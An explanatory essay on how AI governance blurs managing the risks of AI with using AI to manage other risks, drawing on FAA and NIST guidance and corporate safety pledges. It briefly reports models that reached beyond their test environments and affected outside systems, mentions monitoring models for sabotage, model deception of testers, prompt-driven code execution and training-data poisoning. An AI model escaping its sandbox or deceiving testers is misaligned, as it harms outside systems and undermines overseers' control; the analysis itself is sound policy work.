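# How AI governance confuses using AI to manage risks with managing the risks of AI

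## What the distinction is and how the two get mixed up

In policy documents, company pledges and research budgets, "AI safety" is used to mean both making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe and using them to make something else safer. A company does the first when it checks, before releasing a new model, whether the model would help a novice build a biological weapon. A weather service does the second when it uses an AI model to forecast floods, because the danger comes from the river and the model helps people avoid it.

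Using AI to manage risks and managing the risks of AI are both worth doing, but they require different skills, and success in one is no evidence of success in the other. A government could double its spending on AI flood models and save many lives without learning anything about whether the newest chatbot can guide someone through making a pathogen.

Companies already run the weapons test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, records that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. One way to run such a test is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with, say, only an internet search. The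 gap between their results measures what the model adds.

### A test of two questions

Two questions sort most cases. Is AI the source of the danger? Is AI the tool of protection?

*Safety of AI* is work that uses means other than AI to stop AI systems from causing harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. *AI for safety* uses AI to protect against dangers from other sources. *Overlap work* uses AI to protect against dangers from AI. *AI promotion* is support for AI research, access or adoption that nobody claims will reduce a danger.

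| Activity | Is AI the source of the danger? | Is AI the tool of protection? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain a downloadable model for harm, before its release, to see how dangerous it could become | Yes | No | Safety of AI |
| An aircraft's collision-avoidance system relies on risk models from machine learning | No | Yes | AI for safety |
| A bank's model flags payments from stolen cards | No | Yes | AI for safety |
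| An AI system finds and repairs flaws in critical software before AI-assisted attackers reach them | Yes | Yes | Overlap work |
| One model watches another for signs of sabotage | Yes | Yes | Overlap work |
| A ministry pays for start-ups' computing time | No | No | AI promotion |

Several of these examples are real. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes the retraining test as a priority. The collision-avoidance system is ACAS X, an example from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, whose *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* covers "both the safety of AI and the use of AI for safety". Automated software repair is the goal of the AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI companies work with the US government.

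The question about the source of danger is close to a definition that the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend in *What Is AI Safety?* They hold that a research project belongs to the field exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Flood forecasting doesn't meet this condition, but automated software repair does if the threat is AI-assisted attackers, because the definition doesn't depend on what tool a project uses. Overlap work therefore counts as AI safety on their definition, which seems right.

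Whether the work uses AI as a tool still matters, because overlap work produces more capable AI and a weapons test does not. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) points out that abilities that help defenders in cybersecurity and biosecurity may also speed up attackers. Anyone adding up what a country spends on AI risk will therefore want to see spending on overlap work listed separately.

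It is not always clear whether a danger comes from AI. Stolen cards are an old problem, so the bank's model counts as AI for safety, but if the same model is used against callers with cloned voices, it becomes overlap work. Software flaws also predate modern AI, but Bengio and colleagues report in the Singapore agenda that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, so it is now hard to treat cyber defence as separate from AI. A workable rule is to classify work by the threat that the funder or author names. If they name none, the test is whether the danger would be about as large in a world without AI, as it would be for a river flood.

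Resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harms, does not fit neatly into one class. Some resilience measures need AI, such as automated patching, while others do not, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Four ways to blur the two

Blurring means presenting, listing or counting AI for safety as if it were safety of AI, or the reverse. It takes four forms, some much easier to spot than others.

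The easiest way to mix up the two is to put both in a single list. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 comes close to doing this. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) interprets "safety" in that order to include civil rights, job disruption, biosecurity, and the safe enjoyment of gains from innovation. The last is a worthwhile aim, but it is closer to promoting AI than to preventing harm. A list can also mix categories without misleading anyone. In the Singapore agenda, the priorities on cyber misuse include harder tests of a model's ability to carry out attacks (safety of AI) and better AI tools for defenders (overlap work). Each item has its own description and addresses a danger that AI creates, so readers can easily tell the categories apart.

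A heading can also name one activity while the text under it covers the other. For example, a strategy might have a chapter called "AI safety" that describes cameras that watch for forest fires, and someone who read only the table of contents wouldn't notice the mismatch. Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so an English heading can be more specific than the original.

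Budgets can blur the distinction by pooling money for different purposes. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company behind ChatGPT, pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions for AI resilience, according to Bengio and colleagues in the International AI Safety Report. Without a breakdown, the share for AI resilience could be most of the money or very little of it.

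The confusion is worst in counts, because the two are mixed before anyone sees the number. Suppose an analyst searches a database of research grants for "AI" and "safety". The search returns a study of whether language models deceive their testers and a system that checks whether builders are wearing helmets. The analyst then reports the total as "AI safety research". The only way to separate the two is to sort the grants one at a time.

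None of this requires bad faith. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", something different groups can share without agreeing on what it means. He is writing about rival accounts of the harm AI does, but the idea applies here too. A flood agency and a team of weapons testers can sign the same declaration if nobody presses them on the wording, and sometimes vague wording is needed to get both to sign.

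### Safety versus security

Researchers also disagree about whether to call various problems with AI systems "safety" or "security" problems. That dispute sounds similar to the confusion between using AI to manage risks and managing the risks of AI, but it is a separate issue.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. Safety deals with unintended harm, and security deals with attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. If noise changes a letter, the number Bob calculates won't match, so he knows something went wrong. The checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, Eve, who can alter the message and recalculate the number. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The same damage can therefore require different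 defenses, depending on whether someone caused it deliberately. In a hospital, it is a safety problem if a model misreads an X-ray because the image is flawed, and a security problem if an attacker poisons the model's training data to skew diagnoses.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on the direction of protection. Safety protects the world from the system, and security protects the system from attackers. Intent and direction usually lead to the same classification, but they conflict when a criminal asks a model that nobody has hacked for help with an attack. This is a security problem by intent, because the harm is deliberate, but a safety problem by direction, because the harm flows outward from the model. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues count malicious misuse under safety and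 keep "security" for technical interference, such as cyberattacks on the system or leaks of its code.

Safety and security also differ in who sets the standard. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) judges safety against the risk that society will tolerate, and security against a policy that the system's owner writes. It concludes that frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' documented plans for managing the risks of more capable models, look much more like security.

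People who disagree about the hospital model still agree that the harm would come through the model, not from an outside hazard such as a flood. By the two-question test, both camps are working on safety of AI. Guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), for example, is security work by any definition, and it also matters for safety because anyone who has the weights can run the model, with or without the developer's safeguards.

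The argument is still useful because it shows how the choice of a word can determine which research gets funded. As Qi and colleagues note, a US National Science Foundation programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems explicitly excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. A separate defence programme funded that work. Safety and security have long been split elsewhere too. Diplomats negotiated over nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and the two fields developed different rules for sharing information.

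Qi and colleagues also describe how policy could omit a topic by accident. In their scenario, academics campaign for "AI safety" rules, assuming these cover security. Legislators who are used to treating safety and security as separate then write a bill that leaves security out. The scenario is plausible but hypothetical. Lin and colleagues also warn that unclear terms dilute research and misalign policy, but they do not test whether this has happened.

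Two other papers describe related confusions. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that "safety" in AI has merged with alignment (steering a model towards human intentions) and capability testing, which are displacing established safety engineering in defence. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that loose use of safety and security terms can give a false sense of assurance. The same warning applies to confusing the use of AI to manage risks with managing the risks of AI, since a ministry that lists forty projects using AI against floods and fraud under "AI safety" may look as though it has the subject covered.

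### The widening of "safety"

Some writers also complain that "safety" now covers too many harms. Fearnley and Habli (2025) give the fullest account of this complaint in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who traced how the meanings of words for harm expand. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word later came to cover milder behaviour, such as single or unintended acts, an expansion Haslam calls vertical creep. It also came to cover new kinds of behaviour and new settings, such as offices and the internet, which he calls horizontal creep.

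Fearnley and Habli take their baseline from safety science, which defines a safe system as one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. From there, AI safety has expanded horizontally to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice (biased hiring, damage to democracy) and existential risk. It has also expanded vertically to less severe harms, such as chatbots making their users more anxious. They don't judge whether this is progress or regress. A wider concept puts pressure on developers to spell out which harms they have considered and why, but it also creates factions and draws complaints. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, for example, said that the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched safety to "Pretty much all values under the sun".

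How much creep there has been depends on the starting point. Fearnley and Habli treat existential risk as a recent addition to a field about machinery and physical injury. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see nearly the opposite, a community that treats catastrophe as its central concern and bias and privacy as marginal. They want both included. Lin and colleagues' history supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini on the order of events, at least within AI, where discussion of safety from the mid-2000s centred on hypothetical machines with superhuman intelligence.

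These disputes can have practical consequences. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers discrimination among other harms, with California's SB 1047, which dealt with mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could meet the standards in either document without meeting those in the other.

Yet every harm in this debate comes from an AI system, including all of Fearnley and Habli's examples, from unfair loan decisions to a superintelligence that seizes control of infrastructure. Blurring brings in harms from other sources, such as rivers. Creep alone would not do that, even if the field grew to cover every hurt feeling caused by a chatbot.

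The two overlap in one way. Fearnley and Habli mention "safetywashing", the practice of passing off general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. AI for safety lends itself to this because a better flood forecaster is primarily a more capable model.

### Frontier models and their risks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Definitions differ on borderline cases. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines the frontier by capability in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). It sets no threshold for a model's size or computing power, so what counts as frontier changes as the technology advances. Its definition also includes leading specialised models, and agents and robots built on frontier models.

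The World Internet Conference sorts AI risks into five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, gradual effects on society, and catastrophe. It judges that crime, false information and problems in critical systems already cause harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The narrower term "frontier model risks" means severe harms that the most capable models could cause or enable, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control.

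In the Singapore agenda, Bengio and colleagues report that models have outperformed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards. They estimate that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so an ability that a company keeps behind safeguards today could be available for anyone to download within a year.

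There is also an economic reason to worry about work on frontier model risks. Banks will pay for fraud detection and airlines for collision avoidance, but few customers will pay for a test that could delay a product. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues observe that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create and have limited incentives to invest in resilience. Work on these risks therefore probably depends more on public money and political attention, and would suffer more if either went elsewhere. Governments already have little spare capacity. When the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries in 2026, most did fairly well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation, and fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

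### Three claims and the evidence for each

People who complain about muddled terms tend to make three claims at once when they go straight from the wording to the wasted money.

The document itself, in the original language where translation matters, can show that a text or budget blurs the distinction, and one clear passage can be enough. Readers can ask whether each item uses AI to manage risks and whether it manages the risks of AI, then check whether a heading, list or total treats the two kinds as the same.

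Showing that attention or money for frontier model risks fell requires figures over time for budgets, staff or agenda space, with the same definition throughout, which close reading cannot replace. Such figures are harder to get when the distinction is blurred, because a count that combines using AI to manage risks with managing the risks of AI cannot show that either has shrunk.

Budget shares can also mislead. A programme might spend $10 million on testing models and nothing on anything else, then the next year spend $12 million on testing and $48 million on flood and fraud tools, all under "AI safety". Testing's share of the budget would fall from 100% to 20%, even though spending on it rose by a fifth. If the extra $48 million was never going to go to testing, the smaller share doesn't mean that testing lost any funding.

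The claim that the blurring caused the loss is the hardest to show, because it depends on what would have happened with clearer wording. The money might have moved anyway because a new government had new priorities, companies lobbied, or rivalry between countries drew funding towards whatever looked like winning. A minister may also understand the distinction and still prefer flood defences. Good evidence would be a record of officials who believed that AI-for-safety projects had already met the need, or a comparison between similar agencies that differed mainly in their wording. The blurring would also have to predate the shift in money.

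Showing diversion requires evidence both that something was lost and that the confusion caused the loss. Blurring the distinction may sometimes help, because a vague heading might bring in a ministry that would never have paid for model testing alone. Proving that a bill left out security because of a misunderstanding over "safety" would require an actual bill, an earlier draft that included security, and evidence that someone removed it for that reason.

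## Aviation and cybersecurity guidance that separates the two

Some official documents cover both the safety of AI and the use of AI for safety without confusing them. Two American examples are the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) released in 2024, and a draft guide to AI and cybersecurity from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

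### How the FAA divided its roadmap

The FAA's roadmap started as a plan for the safety of AI alone. Companies wanted to put machine learning into aircraft but didn't know what evidence the agency would accept, so in 2022 an advisory committee recommended that it write a plan. According to Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, a set of slides by the agency's chief technical adviser on AI, staff began writing in May 2023. During this work, they met with industry and saw how much AI could do to make flying safer, and "the scope of the roadmap was expanded to introduce this topic" (Pham, 2024).

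Adding a second subject under the first one's title could easily have blurred the two, but the FAA gave the new subject its own short chapter. Pages 7 to 16 deal mainly with the safety of AI, including how to certify a trained model. "AI for Safety" gets page 17 and two sentences on page 18. The plans for next steps run to about three pages on assuring AI and less than one on using it, and all seven milestones for certification policy and industry standards concern assurance. The roadmap contains no spending figures, so these page counts don't show how the FAA divides its budget, but a reader could hardly mistake the addition for the main subject.

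The FAA's research timetable lists five tasks under each heading, but two of those under the use of AI in the safety lifecycle belong under safety of AI. One is to test a way of monitoring an AI system's performance during operation, and the other is to evaluate standards for verifying AI algorithms. Moving them would put seven tasks under safety of AI and leave three under the use of AI. Pham, the FAA's own adviser, seems to classify the monitoring task differently from the timetable, since his slides put runtime assurance, which means monitoring a system while it operates, under safety of AI. The mistake is easy to find because the timetable gives a one-line description of each task.

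Officials' own use of AI, such as for office work, is another separate matter. The FAA planned another strategy for its wider uses of AI. The *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), from the FAA's parent department, has since set rules for staff. The FAA also meant to update the roadmap periodically, but Version I still appears to be the only one.

### Why a safety tool needs assurance of its own

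The roadmap's best example of AI for safety also shows why the other chapter is needed. Airliners carry a device that detects nearby aircraft and alerts the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. Engineers designed the older version, TCAS, around a set of scenarios. According to the FAA, the newer standard, ACAS X, replaces that design with weighted risk models developed through machine learning.

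ACAS X is AI for safety, but it could cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent if it told a pilot to descend into the path of an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely below. We can't infer from its purpose how often that would happen.

US aviation rules already require a designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that any failure has acceptable consequences. With conventional software, engineers start from what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for each system and then each component, and check that every requirement traces back to the one above. When the lowest level of the design is a trained model, such as a neural network with thousands of weights, engineers can't complete this tracing because they can't say which requirement each weight serves. The usual failure analysis is also difficult, because engineers can't list the effects of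 a failure they can't identify in advance.

The FAA suggests heavy stress testing of the component, then tests of the system and the whole aircraft. It also wants research on a backup that takes over when the AI's output crosses a set limit. But the FAA also asks why the backup shouldn't be the main system if it can guarantee safe performance.

All of this is easier when the model stops changing before it enters service. The FAA calls such a model "learned AI" and expects that regulators and industry could agree on assurance methods for the model's most critical uses in three to five years. "Learning AI" continues to adapt in flight, so testing today's version gives little evidence about next month's. The FAA gives learning AI lower priority and expects it to remain at an early research stage for more than three years.

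*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on a three-year study that researchers finished in September 2024, describes great potential for AI in collision avoidance but uncertainty about how to certify it with confidence.

AI used on the ground needs assurance too. The FAA hopes that large language models will help test aircraft software, and that one model might eventually read every document about an aircraft and find the gaps, which no single person can do. It also warns that a model may invent material. It holds companies responsible for their evidence however they produce it, so a manufacturer can't offer an AI's check as proof.

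Pham also asks whether AI could assure the safety of AI. The roadmap's second research objective is to use AI "to assure and improve safety". His slides add "of AI systems" to the end of that objective, which moves it from AI for safety in general to the overlap, where AI is used to make AI safe. He may not have intended the change, but it would matter to anyone sorting research projects by their stated aims.

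### NIST's three focus areas

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that an organisation should aim for, such as keeping an inventory of its data. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (December 2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, asked what AI changes in each outcome and sorted the answers into three focus areas called Secure, Defend and Thwart. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* describes these more plainly as securing AI in the enterprise, using AI to protect the enterprise, and protecting the enterprise from AI.

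The row on identifying and recording threats shows how much the advice differs.

| Focus area | Advice from Megas and colleagues | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Consider that an attacker could manipulate a language model into running code, and that unfamiliar input can produce unexpected output | The organisation's own AI is a source of danger |
| Defend | Use AI to flag unusual behaviour and analyse reports of threats; log threats, such as deepfakes, that could mislead the defensive AI | AI is the tool of protection, and attackers can turn it into a weak point |
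| Thwart | Train staff to recognise emails, chatbots, audio and video that attackers make with AI | AI is the attacker's tool |

All three cells have the highest priority, but the work would probably fall to different people: engineers who set the model's permissions, analysts who watch the network, and whoever runs staff training. By the two-question test, Secure and Thwart are safety of AI here, because the danger comes from AI and the protection is a restriction or a training course. Defend is AI for safety when the intruder uses ordinary methods and overlap work when the intruder uses AI. The lesson of ACAS X also applies to Defend, because the advice to use AI comes with advice to watch for attacks on it. Megas and colleagues label the benefits "opportunities" and the cautions "considerations".

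NIST draws the three areas as overlapping circles, with "AI-aware cybersecurity" in the middle, and the tables overlap too. In the row on learning from evaluations, the Thwart column suggests AI-assisted defences to match the pace of AI-enabled attacks, then refers the reader to the Defend column for guidance. This helps a security manager, who needs to know about these defences under either heading, but anyone who added up the costs of the three focus areas would count them twice.

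The draft still blurs the distinction in its priority scores. Each Defend cell has a single score from 1 to 3, even when it contains both an opportunity and a caution. In the row on legal duties, Defend scores 1, the most urgent, while Secure and Thwart score 3. A reader could take the 1 to mean that AI is very useful for compliance work, or that defensive AI creates serious legal problems when it handles private data. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), prepared for the agency's April 2026 working session on the draft, proposed dropping the scores and gave this ambiguity as one of several reasons.

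NIST received over 1,400 comments in 144 submissions, which repeatedly asked it to explain more clearly what the focus areas are and how they relate. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the May session favoured a spreadsheet with one sheet for each focus area and another that combines them. A company that only wants to protect its own chatbot could then filter out everything about using AI for defence.

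NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026. In mid-November its project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no later version. The page had been renamed NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". The new term covers the same systems as the old one, including ordinary text and image generators. NIST still separates the two subjects, which it describes as "cybersecurity of SI and SI for cybersecurity".

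Elsewhere, NIST covers the two subjects in separate publications. *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) describes an August draft on using AI for cybersecurity analysis. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft on attacks against AI agents and how to mitigate them.

### What made separation easy, and whether it carries over

The FAA had a legal reason to keep its subjects separate. As Pham notes, it "only has authority to regulate Safety". The roadmap therefore leaves out the use of AI to fit more flights into the same airspace, which might be worthwhile but doesn't make anyone safer. It covers bias only where bias affects safety, as when a system that monitors pilots' health works better for some ethnic groups than for others. Because an applicant must prove that each system complies, it can't offer the benefits of one AI tool in place of evidence about another.

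A legal duty can't fully explain the separation, though, because NIST's framework is voluntary and still keeps the two subjects apart. Both agencies started from a field that was well organised before AI arrived. The FAA's principle is to place AI "within the aviation context rather than aviation within an AI context". Aviation engineers already had defined hazards, such as mid-air collisions, and a scale for ranking failures from "catastrophic" down to "no safety effect". Megas and colleagues started from 106 existing cybersecurity outcomes, and for many of these they wrote that standard practices apply. For example, NIST considers encrypting model weights no different from encrypting any other stored data. Some commenters replied that stolen weights, prompt attacks and tainted training data go beyond standard controls, so the existing list may not fit AI as well as it seems.

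The aviation test, which is whether a system performs its intended function, works much less well for general-purpose models. A model that drafts emails, writes code and answers questions about chemistry has no single function to test. An airline can avoid this problem by giving the model one job, such as checking maintenance reports, and testing it on that. The model's developer can't, because it has to consider every use people might find for the model, including criminal ones.

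A developer also cannot easily copy the FAA's gradual approach of gaining experience with small drones and experimental aircraft before passenger jets. Releasing a model to a few users first is similar, but is no longer possible once the weights are public.

Responsibility is also less clear for AI than in aviation, where the designer answers for the system. In its May essay, NIST was still asking how to divide accountability among AI developers, deployers and users. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about harms including misuse and malfunction, lists the same question as future work.

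Neither agency set out to cover frontier model risks. The Cyber AI Profile excludes everything beyond cybersecurity, so biological weapons tests fall outside it.

A ministry could easily put "safety of AI" and "AI for safety" in different chapters, whatever kind of model it had in mind. Deciding what belongs in each chapter is harder. ACAS X is easy to classify because it is a distinct piece of equipment with one purpose. But a single general-purpose model could be the system that a company has to secure, the tool its analysts use to find intruders and the tool the intruders use to get in. It would then appear in all three of NIST's circles, so the ministry would have to sort projects by what each one does with the model rather than by the system involved.

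## Corporate safety pledges that include a promise to use AI

The two-question test applies to company promises as well as government guidance. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Seven of the commitments deal with dangers from the companies' own products. The eighth is to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems to help address society's greatest challenges", such as climate change and cancer.

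Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments.

### Sorting the eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) has the full text.

| Commitment | What the companies promise | Class |
|---|---|---|
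| 1. Red-teaming | Attack their own models, with help from outside experts, to find dangers such as help with weapons | Safety of AI |
| 2. Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | Safety of AI |
| 3. Weight security | Limit access to unreleased model weights and watch for insider threats | Safety of AI |
| 4. Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | Safety of AI |
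| 5. Provenance | Mark AI-generated audio and images so that users can recognise them | Safety of AI |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in tests | Safety of AI |
| 7. Societal risk research | Study bias, threats to privacy and harm to children | Safety of AI |
| 8. Greatest challenges | Build AI for climate, cancer and cyber defence; train students and workers; explain AI to citizens | AI for safety, overlap work and AI promotion |

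The eighth commitment covers all three of the other classes. Using AI to detect cancer or adapt to climate change is AI for safety, and work on cyber threats is overlap work if the attackers use AI. Training workers "to prosper from the benefits of AI" is AI promotion. Helping citizens understand the technology is harder to classify, because someone who knows that chatbots invent references is less likely to be harmed by one. But the commitment doesn't mention any danger, so this probably counts as promotion too.

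Some of the first seven commitments have little to do with frontier model risks. Watermarks and research on bias address risks of AI, but they wouldn't stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. The red-teaming commitment would do more, since its list of dangers includes biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and models that copy themselves. But the July version covers only new models that are more powerful overall than any already on the market, so a company could release a weaker model without red-teaming it and not break the commitment.

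The eighth commitment also covers work companies want to do anyway, since they can sell a model that detects cancer. None of this makes it a bad promise, and there would be no confusion if companies had made it in a separate document about the benefits of AI.

The July text partly distinguishes the purpose of the eighth commitment, the promise to use AI, from that of the first. The White House put the first two commitments under "Safety", the next two under "Security" and the last four under "Trust", and explained that earning trust includes using AI to meet great challenges.

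The September announcement is worded less carefully. The full title of the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as "to manage the risks posed by AI", and the promise about cancer and climate change is listed among them. The announcement also lists other steps that the administration had taken to ensure safe and responsible development, including $140 million for seven new AI research institutes, but doesn't mention any danger that the institutes would reduce. Someone who read only the title would expect every item to be about the risks of AI.

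### How the promise spread to the G7 and Seoul

In October 2023 the promise appeared in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code with 11 actions. The code drew on the White House commitments. Inflection AI, one of the first seven companies to sign those commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code "builds on" them. The two texts also share wording. Both tell developers to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks and add that such abilities "could also have useful defensive applications".

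The code repeats the promise as action 9, with a few changes. It refers to "the world's" challenges instead of "society's", and its examples are the climate crisis, global health and education. It drops cyber threats, the only example that involved both using AI to manage risks and managing the risks of AI. Work on climate and health still counts as AI for safety, while the passages on education and digital literacy are AI promotion.

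The G7 also changed the verb: companies "develop and deploy" AI for these challenges in the White House text, but "prioritize" its development in the G7 code. Action 8 of the code uses the same verb for research on risks and investment in reducing them. The code gives no guidance on which priority a company should choose if it has staff for only one. In the code's favour, its introduction makes clear that it is meant both to seize benefits and to address risks, so including both is consistent with its purpose.

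The promise next appeared in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 organisations, including Samsung, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, agreed to at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the preamble, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies affirm eight "current best practices related to frontier AI safety". These are the eight White House commitments in their original order, and the last is to develop and deploy frontier AI "to help address the world's greatest challenges".

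This is the clearest blurring of the distinction in the three documents. Under the two-question test, building a model to find tumours is not a frontier AI safety practice. The drafters seem to have copied the White House headings into one long sentence and, like the G7, changed "society's" to "the world's". They probably didn't decide that building such a model was a safety practice.

The promise to use AI on great challenges probably did little harm either, because it is in the preamble. The new obligations are in the eight numbered paragraphs that follow, none of which mentions great challenges. Companies have to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they will stay below them. If they can't stay below them, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all. They also had to publish a safety framework focused on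 severe risks before the next summit. Building an excellent cancer model would not meet any of these obligations.

### The 2026 accord leaves the promise out

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI. All of the companies except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments.

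Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through the text and quotes parts of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
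- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

All four commitments in the accord concern the safety of AI. Neither Webindia123 nor *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a promise to use AI for great challenges. The accord is only a page long, plus signatures, so both would probably have mentioned one. The closest phrase is about building "a positive future for the American people and the world".

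Recent events may explain the narrower focus. Mascellino links the wording on hacking to a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had reached beyond their test environments. These incidents had already affected outside systems, so the signatories may have considered them more pressing than cancer research.

A list of safety commitments can be weak even when it doesn't include a promise to use AI. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The reported layers also omit weight security, watermarks and public reporting, which were all in the 2023 list. Trump promoted AI outside the accord that day. According to Basu, he launched an AI-powered website for federal services in the morning and vowed not to "stifle"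 the technology.

The administration also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order from June 2026. As of September, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not check it for a similar promise. In a coalition letter on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump to publish it.

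### What companies documented

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the 16 signatories had kept their 2023 promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each taken from the White House's wording. The red-teaming commitment became three indicators: whether a company tests its models internally, whether it brings in outside testers, and whether the tests cover every type of risk that the White House named.

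A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Press reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Apple had also had the least time, because it signed only five months before the cut-off.

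| Commitment | Indicators | Average score across 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Societal risk research | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | 34% |
| Weight security | 3 | 23% |

The provenance average is so high partly because companies that don't make audio or image models had nothing to watermark and got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

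For weight security, the abstract gives 17%, not 23%, though it comes last either way. Palantir's score almost certainly explains the whole discrepancy. Wang and colleagues' table gives Palantir all three points for weight security, but their introduction lists it among 11 companies with none, and they report in their results section that no company got full marks. Removing the three points lowers the weight security figure from 23% to 17%, and Palantir's overall score from the 47% in the table to the 37% in the text.

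The tie between great challenges and red-teaming also needs qualifying. Only one of the three indicators for great challenges is about building AI. The second is about education and training, and no company met the third, helping citizens understand the technology. At least nine companies documented work on AI for great challenges. Seven documented internal red-teaming and eight documented external red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the risks on the White House's list.

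The overall score therefore mixes using AI to manage risks with managing the risks of AI. Wang and colleagues set out to measure whether companies kept their promises, so they were right to include the eighth. But a reader could easily take the score as a safety ranking, and three of the 30 points have nothing to do with making AI safe. Without those three, OpenAI drops from 25 of 30 points to 23 of 27 (85%), while Anthropic keeps all 24 of its points and moves into first place with 89%.

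### Did the easy promise replace the hard one?

If companies used the eighth commitment as a substitute for red-teaming, they could publicise their climate projects, point to the list they had signed, and skip the expensive tests. Companies with high scores on great challenges would then tend to have low scores on red-teaming.

IBM fits this pattern, scoring 67% on great challenges and 0% on red-teaming. Anthropic scored the reverse, with 0% and 100%. But OpenAI scored 67% and 100%, and Apple scored 0% on both, so a few cases can't show whether the pattern holds generally.

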